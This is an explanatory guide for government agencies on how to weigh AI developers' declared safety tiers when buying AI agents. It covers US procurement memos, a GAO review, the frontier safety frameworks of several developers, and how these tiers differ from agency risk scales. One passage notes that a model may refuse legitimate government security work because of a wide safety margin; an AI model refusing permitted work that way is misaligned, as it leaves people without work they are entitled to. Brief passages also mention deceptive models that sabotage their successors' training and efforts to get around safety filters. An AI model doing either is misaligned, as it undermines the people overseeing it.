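# How government buyers should weigh AI developers' self-declared safety levels

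## How agencies buy AI agents and what developers tell them

Developers of advanced AI models sort their models into risk tiers, under rules they write themselves, and publish reports on the tests behind the sorting. The tier a developer assigns to its own model is the model's declared safety level. Many public agencies encounter these declarations as customers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does central purchasing for the US government, announced in September 2026 that its discounted deals had given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. About 500 federal, state and local organizations use Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026).

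### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at the time of its release. A current example is Claude Fable 5.2, introduced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The developer is the company that trains the model, in this case Anthropic. An AI agent is a system that runs on a model and takes actions through tools and accounts, with limited human direction at each step. One example is Claude Code, which writes and edits software on a programmer's instructions. Anthropic reports that Utah gave it to 34 software developers in ten state agencies. An integrator is a company that builds a product for an agency on another company's model, such as a claims-processing assistant that runs on an OpenAI model.

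A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each finding triggers. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card is the developer's report on a model's tests, known faults and safeguards, usually published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a plainly declared safety level. The company judged that the model had "CB-1" capabilities, which means it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model fell short of "CB-2", the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic said it was somewhat uncertain about this judgment.

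Fable and Mythos are one model under two names. Fable is on general sale and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes them for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. A buyer has to know which one it is ordering, because the capability finding describes the underlying model, and the two products give users access to different amounts of its capability. Anthropic says a federal security team has already used Mythos to find and patch a flaw in a critical production system.

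### From requirement to oversight

The main federal rules for buying AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. Its director set duties for each stage of a purchase in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued from the end of September 2025 onward, and to renewals after that date. It does not cover the intelligence agencies, national security systems, or common commercial products in which AI is a side feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

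A purchase begins with a requirement, the agency's account of what it needs the system to do. Under M-25-22, the agency brings together officials from acquisition, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, law and other fields to draw up an initial list of risks and make an early judgment on whether the use is likely to be "high-impact". AI is high-impact when its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, their access to benefits or public safety. Because the label depends on how the AI is used, a developer cannot determine in advance whether it applies for every customer.

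Market research comes next. This is the first stage where a system card can help, because an official can read it before talking to any vendor. Vought emphasizes demonstrations at this stage. Agencies should seek tests in scenarios close to the real operating environment, including the specific features of their own networks.

The solicitation, the formal request for offers, is where the developer's documents enter by rule. In a second memorandum, M-26-04, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things whenever they solicit a large language model:

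- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system and/or data card
- resources for end users
- a way for users to send feedback

The memorandum carries out an executive order against ideological bias in federal AI, and agencies gather the documents only to check that a model is "truth-seeking" and neutral. The memorandum does not require them to read a card's sections on weapons or hacking.

A footnote in M-26-04 lets an agency use the disclosures more broadly in evaluating offers if its solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency that wants a declared safety level to count must therefore say so in the solicitation; otherwise its evaluators may have a system card full of safety findings and no factor under which to score them. Departments have passed the bias rules down at different speeds. DOE's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) instructed the Energy Department's contracting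 officers in May 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's guidance to acquisition leaders on the same two principles came in October.

When offers come in, M-25-22 requires agencies to test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". Evaluators can then compare the developer's results with the agency's own, which is almost the only chance to do so before the contract is awarded.

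The award fixes the contract terms. Under M-25-22, these must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which should resemble what the system will handle in real use and be inaccessible to the vendor. The vendor must supply the access and time for this work. If the vendor runs the tests instead, the agency must require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. M-25-22 only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it replaces the old one. A developer's safety statement could become a binding promise at this stage. GSA also has its own AI-specific contract language, which takes effect on 19 October 2026 according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

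Before the system goes live, an agency official must grant an authorization to operate, the formal acceptance of its security risk, often with the help of FedRAMP, the shared federal assessment programme for cloud services. Throughout the contract, agencies watch for new risks, weigh the system's value against its cost and, where practicable, decide in advance what would make them stop using it. The developer's statements keep changing during this time. Anthropic, for example, dated its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced Fable 5.2 ten weeks later. Both memoranda state only that agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new features and updated disclosures.

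M-25-22 has no provision on system cards or developers' risk tiers. It mainly asks buyers to define their use, test the product for that use and keep the right to continue testing.

### Routes to a model, and who can answer for it

A security officer may ask whether the developer tested the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, that the agency will run. Who can answer depends on how the agency got the model.

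An agency that buys directly from the developer is dealing with the best-informed seller available, because the developer's own staff ran the tests. In July 2025 the Defense Department made agreements with ceilings of $200 million with four leading AI companies, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A developer that negotiates directly can also set conditions. *Agentic AI in Government Innovation* (Green and Hahm, 2026) describes how Anthropic wrote limits into its agreement on autonomous weapons targeting and domestic surveillance without meaningful human oversight. Pentagon officials objected that such decisions belong to US law and agency authority, and in March 2026 Anthropic sued the department. The agreements were also "other transactions", which mostly fall outside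 the ordinary procurement regulation, so the department had fewer of the standard protections. GAO had earlier found that this form of agreement carries a risk of less accountability and transparency.

Agencies that build their own tools can instead reach a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The cloud company can then answer the officer's questions about hosting and access, and the developer can answer those about the model's test results. But only the agency can answer questions about the instructions and account connections that turned the model into an agent, because it set those up itself.

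When an agency buys through a third party such as an integrator, what it can learn about the model depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate through that party. Vought notes in M-26-04 that more information is generally available closer to the original developer. Agencies may ask the third party to disclose its own changes to the model's output, such as extra filters, standing instructions or further training. Any of these could make the product behave differently from the model the developer tested, and the developer's system card will not mention them.

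Agencies sometimes get a model they didn't ask for. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not required. According to GAO, such purchases give agencies new capabilities sooner, but without AI terms in the contract, agencies run more risk of unexpected costs and of the model becoming less reliable over time. M-26-04 now requires agencies to request information about language models inside other software as well, which helps if the agency notices that the software contains one.

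OneGov, which GSA launched in April 2025, is less a separate route than a set of prices and terms that can sit on top of the others. GSA negotiates once, and agencies then order from its schedule of approved vendors. The first round was close to free: Green and Hahm recount that Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 in August 2025, and that OpenAI and Google struck similar deals. The newer agreements charge by use. GSA's *Buy SI*, a purchasing page that uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI, listed these offers in late November 2026:

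| Product | Price | Offer ends | How to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise (Anthropic) | 40% off usage | January 2029 | Reseller |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | 50% off usage | December 2028 | Reseller |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Reseller |
| Grok for Government Teams (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Reseller |
| Enterprise Pro for Government (Perplexity) | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | GSA's online store |

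The last column matters most for safety questions. A reseller processes the order and may know nothing about the model beyond its public system card. GSA also lets agencies order OpenAI's models directly from the company or through cloud marketplaces, at the same discount. An agency with hard questions has reason to order directly even when the price is the same.

GSA also runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can use models from several developers. GSA officials told GAO that they test the performance of leading models and track the results over time. A buyer can therefore also ask GSA about a model, although tests of performance and reliability differ from the dangerous-capability tests in a safety framework.

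### How purchases have gone so far

The best evidence on how agencies handle this is the same GAO review, published in April 2026. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions in depth at four agencies: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA), and GSA. It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. For its list of challenges, GAO also spoke to the Commerce Department and included only problems it could confirm at all five agencies.

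Six survived:

- too few technical experts
- uncertain rights over data and intellectual property
- procurement that moves more slowly than the technology
- poorly defined requirements and contract terms
- difficulty with testing, both early and continuous
- opaque pricing

Several procurement problems affect how agencies can use a developer's safety claims. Officials on a VA project to speed up benefits claims lacked the technical expertise to write effective evaluation factors easily, and an agency needs those factors if a system card is to count. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to meet a deadline, then found that they could not require the vendor to test the product after award. The new OneGov agreement with OpenAI does at least incorporate GSA's AI terms. VA leaders said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. If Anthropic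 kept releasing models at its autumn pace, a system card from the start of that process would describe a model several versions old by the end.

Testing was hard across agencies. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist. GAO's summary of M-25-22 describes testing before award as "encouraged", which is weaker than the memorandum's "must". If GAO reads the requirement as only encouragement, busy contracting offices may do the same.

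The review's central finding was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases or had a policy requiring it. VA dropped a tool for spotting signs of suicide risk in veterans' survey responses because the improvement did not justify the cost, but it did not record any lessons for its other suicide-prevention projects. FEMA staff noticed that a damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but did not document the problem. GAO recommended that each agency require its staff to collect and share lessons, and all four agreed. At the time, an agency that found a model behaving worse than its system card suggested had no routine way to warn the next buyer.

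The review has limits as a guide to buying agents. GAO chose the 13 cases for variety and does not generalize from them. Only four involved generative AI, and the newest contract predates M-25-22, so the review cannot show whether the memorandum's testing terms work. The auditors also did not examine how anyone used a developer's declared safety level. The review does show that an official reading such a declaration will be short of experts, will often be working with contract terms someone else wrote, and will lack notes from the last agency that tried a similar purchase. Because the declaration is about a model, the official also has to work out what it justifies believing about a specific system configured for a specific job.

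## What a declared safety level asserts

A developer that assigns its model to a risk tier claims that the model has or lacks a particular dangerous capability, that its safeguards are adequate, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. A buyer can accept any one of these claims and still doubt the other two.

All three appear in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026. On capability, the company treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, the one for novel weapons. On safeguards, it released the model with the same expanded biology protections as Claude Fable 5.1. On remaining risk, it rated the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low. It refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the full argument behind that rating.

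The claims about capability and safeguards can change independently. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work. The filters still bar dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. The change did not require the model to become less capable, so a buyer who had noted only the capability finding would have missed it.

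### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds, all concerning very large-scale catastrophe. Two are the weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. The third covers AI systems with enough access, autonomy and skill at deception to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, though Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research.

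Anthropic expects the sabotage threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, but says it may later apply to systems deployed in government.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-1, the two are close. The company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include automated filters on conversations, access controls for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. It expects these protections to meet its industry recommendation but does not guarantee that they will.

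The two columns differ more for CB-2. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider set of uses, and to share likely threat pathways and policy proposals with officials. Its recommendation to the industry is much more demanding. Developers would need safeguards that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to break reliably, and security roughly at "SL4", a level on a scale from the research organization RAND that is meant to hold off most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, so an official who quotes them as the company's own commitments would be mistaken.

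Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Both bodies must explicitly approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

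Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and is redacted so heavily that an outside reader could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its safety conclusions were right.

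Anthropic uses outside testers before release, and the Opus 5.5 card describes external findings as "consistent with" the company's conclusion on AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, contributed unpaid testing on this subject but cautioned that it did not intend the work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The testing is useful evidence on capability, but it is not an outside endorsement of the declared level.

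### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Broadly, a model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model might automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

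OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before release if it makes a High finding. A Critical finding also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI provides for outside testing of capabilities and safeguards, but largely when it judges that a deployment warrants it.

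The framework is vaguer about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, found the structure more sensible than before but objected that the safeguards sections mostly set no level of assurance. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism bears on the second of a declaration's claims, since a buyer can learn from the tier that safeguards must exist, but not how strong the evidence for them must be for OpenAI to accept it.

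In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still bases its own tiers on the Preparedness Framework.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, these cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with a more exploratory approach to misalignment. The company runs early-warning tests, with alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches one, an internal governance body must judge the case for its safety adequate before general release. Under the framework, Google may consult outside parties, including governments, where it considers this appropriate, so a buyer has no guarantee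 of independent review.

xAI, which sells Grok to agencies, took a different approach in its August 2025 framework. It set some limits on how the finished system behaves: for instance, the system should answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted requests. This is easy to check, and it combines the model and its filters in a single number. But a pass says nothing about what the model could do for someone who got past the filters.

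The three tiered schemes do not even cover the same subjects:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | One, which also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattack | No threshold in the policy | High and Critical | One threshold |
| AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two thresholds |
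| Misalignment or sabotage | One threshold | Research topics, no tier | Exploratory |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Removed in 2025 | One threshold |

An agency that asks each vendor for its "cyber level" will get a formal tier from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic tests cyber capabilities and reports the results at length in its system cards, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber tier.

### What "ruled out" and "not ruled out" mean

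Developers can seldom show directly that a model could help someone build a weapon, because a full demonstration would involve building one. Instead, testers usually set tasks that are easier than the real project or that cover one step of it. If the model fails, they have grounds to rule the capability out. Success is harder to interpret, because a model could pass every such task and still be little help with the whole project. The developer must then run more realistic trials, rely on judgment, or admit that it cannot rule the capability out.

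"Not ruled out" describes the evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal results and expert assessments. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do what the Critical threshold describes. But a buyer would be wrong to take the phrase as reassurance, because the company had looked for grounds to exclude the capability and had not found enough.

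A developer in this position can classify the model as a precaution, applying the safeguards for a threshold without settling whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with "ASL-3" protections because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of weapons help that called for them. Similarly, saying that it will "treat" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities commits the developer to the safeguards without fully settling whether the model has those capabilities.

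The term AI Safety Level (ASL) causes some confusion because Anthropic originally used it for both models and safeguards. Since October 2024 it has meant only the safeguards, so a model's ASL now describes its protection. The terms CB-1 and CB-2 describe capability.

As models improve, it has become harder to rule out that they have crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage, so that it would not depend entirely on the threshold judgment.

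Because findings trigger safeguards, a higher tier can mean both more danger and stronger protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gives an example from the cheaper end of the range. The model's cybersecurity capabilities were comparable to those of the larger Claude Opus 5, so it became the first Sonnet model to launch with cyber safeguards like those on Anthropic's most capable models. An agency that banned models above a certain tier might end up with a less capable model that also has weaker filters. That model might suit some jobs, but the agency can't tell from the tier alone.

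Stronger protection also hinders legitimate users. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against attempts to get around its cyber filters while it worked to reduce false alarms. The model could therefore refuse a government security team's legitimate work.

### The biology findings of 2026

A declared level can stay the same while the developer becomes less confident in it, as Anthropic's biology findings show. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A buyer who saw only "CB-2 not crossed" would not have known this.

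Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic reasoned largely by comparison, arguing that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that, in its view, had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 by limiting that model's ability to stand in for scarce experts. The argument is sensible, but any mistake in the Mythos 5.1 finding, which Anthropic held with some uncertainty, would carry over to Opus 5.5.

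The outside commentary *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from the Claude Opus 4.8 card in May. If so, Anthropic judged at least one later and more capable generation without adding an automated CB-2 test.

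Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2, released in November, on difficult scientific problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the main results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario.

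Those numbers suggest considerable help, but Anthropic weighed them against the quality of the work. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant, overestimated how new its minor variations were, and had trouble telling which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but still had pervasive failures of judgment, and it kept the finding below CB-2.

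Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted the method, and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that one day a model will bring a step change, or someone will find a way to overcome the failures that now hold these models back. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," Mowshowitz wrote.

The worry has a clear basis. If a model falls below CB-2 because of particular weaknesses, the finding holds only as long as those weaknesses remain, and comparing each model only with the previous one can make each step look small. Anthropic has also chosen not to fix a passing score in advance. It dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024 on the grounds that they might miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and it concedes in its current policy that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model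 has crossed a threshold. These are fair reasons, but without a fixed score, nobody outside the company can predict when the level will change.

The expanded biology safeguards on Fable and Opus reduce the harm that could result if Anthropic declares CB-2 too late, because they apply even though it has not declared CB-2. Mythos has relaxed safeguards and gets less of this protection, so the accuracy of the CB-2 finding matters more to an agency considering it.

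### Why tiers are hard to compare

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with basic technical training and known weapons, but OpenAI measures the help a model gives compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's CB-1 wording names no baseline year. Anthropic's CB-2 does set a baseline, which is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It also specifies the attacker, for example a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and the harm, an event at least comparable to COVID-19. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or by completing the full production cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. A model could therefore cross one company's upper threshold but not the other's.

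Companies also disagree about which dangers a framework should cover. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its framework, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The revised framework required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that many aspects of the problem need a response from society but thought this did not excuse the company from tracking it. Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. A missing tier for manipulation may therefore reflect a decision made years earlier about what to track, and does not show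 that a model is harmless in that respect.

Comparisons within one company can also fail if it rewords a threshold. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, shortly before it published the Mythos 5 card, and called the change a clarification. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, describes the earlier wording as focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

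The difference could be substantial for a buyer. A model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing a world-class specialist, and Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. This does not prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, which also concerned novel weapons, but "below CB-2" meant something different in June than it did in April.

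The AI-research threshold has moved more often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, clarified this threshold in April and revised it again in July. The threshold is now met if AI has helped to double the overall rate of progress, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. It is not met if AI only keeps progress steady by making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The dispute is difficult partly because a large speed-up compared with a world without AI tools would no longer be enough by itself to meet the threshold.

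Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after a finding. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the original policy included a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. The February rewrite replaced the general commitment with company plans, public goals, regular Risk Reports and promises that depend on what competitors do.

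Anthropic explained that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The argument about competition may be correct, but Anthropic can assign the same tier to two models in different years while making quite different promises about what it would do if its safeguards fell short.

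### How the frameworks score

The most detailed comparison of these documents is Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study from the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

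Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12 on every criterion:

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
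| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The overall ceiling was 54%, the simple average of the four parts' ceilings, so the parts appear to carry equal weight. Governance had the widest gap between median and ceiling. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

Several of the weaknesses relate directly to the claims in a declared level. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" that had no measurable meaning. This makes it especially hard to test a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues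 concluded that the frameworks work better for improving risk management internally than for helping outsiders hold companies to account.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do, and looked more at whether commitments were present than at how good they were. The scoring involved subjective judgment, and the benchmark came from earlier work led by one of the study's co-authors. A buyer therefore cannot read 34% as the probability that a model is safe, or conclude that Anthropic's models are about four times safer than Cohere's. The scores also go out of date when companies revise their documents. Anthropic earned its 34% before it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

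## Why a model's level is not the risk of an agency's use

A developer assigns a safety level without knowing what most customers will do with the model. It bases the level on what a malicious user could achieve with the model's help, or what the model might do while pursuing goals nobody gave it. A benefits office faces other risks, such as the system refusing a valid claim or exposing someone's medical history, and governments have their own scales for these.

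### The scales that governments control

Under FIPS 199, a standard that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2004, agencies rate information and the systems that hold it by estimating the harm if someone read the information without permission, altered it or made it unavailable. Each of the three is rated Low for limited harm, Moderate for serious harm, and High for severe or catastrophic harm. Under a companion standard, the highest of these ratings applies to the whole system. A public database of grant deadlines could therefore be Moderate, because altered dates could cause many applicants to lose funding. The system's rating determines which security controls the agency starts with and how demanding a FedRAMP assessment a cloud service needs.

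The Defense Department has a separate scale for cloud services. Impact Level 2 (IL2) is for public and other low-sensitivity information, IL4 for controlled unclassified information, IL5 for more sensitive unclassified information and some national security systems, and IL6 for information classified up to Secret. Higher levels have stricter rules on separating the department's data from other customers' data and on who may administer the service. A vendor that advertises a model at "IL5" is describing where the model runs, and the same model would contain just as much information about pathogens at IL2.

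OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, classifies the risk of each federal AI use as either high-impact or not. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects, the same test agencies apply in their early judgment under M-25-22. The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, from controlling traffic systems to deciding who gets benefits. An agency can conclude that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition, but an official must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing.

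For high-impact uses, OMB requires seven practices:

- testing before deployment
- an AI impact assessment
- continuing monitoring
- training for operators
- suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

The impact assessment needs comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system, and a signature from the person accepting the risk. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop it. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though they must still follow the practices where feasible. The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver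 every year, and the agency must publish a summary of each one.

OMB keeps this acceptance of risk separate from the authorization of IT systems. An authorization to operate therefore does not settle whether the AI should help make a particular decision, and approval of the use does not show that the system is secure.

Canada uses four levels for automated decisions, from little impact (I) to very high impact (IV). A department finds its level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, including 55 for data and 52 for effects such as harm to rights, health or income. Earning at least 80% of the mitigation points reduces a project's risk score by 15%, which would move a project with 90 risk points from Level III to Level II. After that,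 only a new assessment can lower the level, even if the department carries out the safeguards the level requires.

The questionnaire can understate a project's risk when a department buys a model it cannot inspect. If the department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the lowest-scoring option, and on the risk questions a lower score means lower risk.

The level determines how a system must be reviewed, used and approved. Qualified experts must review projects at Level II and above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level III system needs approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

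| Scale | What it rates | Who assigns it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared safety level | A model's dangerous capabilities | Developer | Safeguards under the developer's framework |
| FIPS 199 | Harm if information or a system is compromised | Agency | Security controls |
| Defense impact levels | Sensitivity of data in a cloud service | Defense Department | Hosting and access rules |
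| High-impact AI | Effect of decisions based on AI output | Agency | Seven practices, unless waived |
| Canada's Levels I to IV | Effect of automating a decision | Department, by questionnaire | Expert review, human involvement and approvals |

### Four uses compared

Suppose an agency uses a small, cheap model to read disability claims and recommend which to refuse. The model falls below every threshold its developer tracks, but M-25-21 still presumes that deciding eligibility for critical benefits is high-impact. The model's inability to help build a weapon has no bearing on whether it reads a medical record correctly, and a weaker model may make more mistakes than a stronger one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also specifically places systems that review benefit applications and recommend approval or denial to an officer within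 the directive's scope.

Suppose a press office drafts announcements with one of the most capable models on sale, which its developer has put in a high tier for biology. A press officer edits every draft, and the model can't publish anything itself. This use would not normally be high-impact, and Canada's guide puts drafting documents outside the directive when it does not affect anyone's rights or interests. The paperwork can also be lighter. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify a list of common uses on a form but required them to report every high-impact use individually.

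The press office still has to consider what data it gives the model, because a draft might contain unreleased market-sensitive figures. The model's level is more likely to cause inconvenience than harm. For example, a health department writing about a virus could trigger the biology filters that come with a high level.

In the third case, a caseworker's agent starts with read-only access to case files. It can still do harm by leaking a file or leaving a crucial fact out of a summary. The model and its declared level stay the same when the agency later gives the agent write access to correct addresses and close inactive cases. But a mistake can then enter the record that every other official relies on, and a wrongly closed case might stop someone's payments.

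The data rating may not change either, because FIPS 199 already covers the harm from a corrupted case file but not how likely an agent is to corrupt one. The risk of the use does change, and M-25-21 calls for agencies to reassess after a "significant modification", which includes a change in functionality that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Canada also requires a new review when a system's functions change, but generally not when a department only moves it to different hosting. Such a move could matter a great deal to a security officer while barely affecting the person whose claim the system is assessing.

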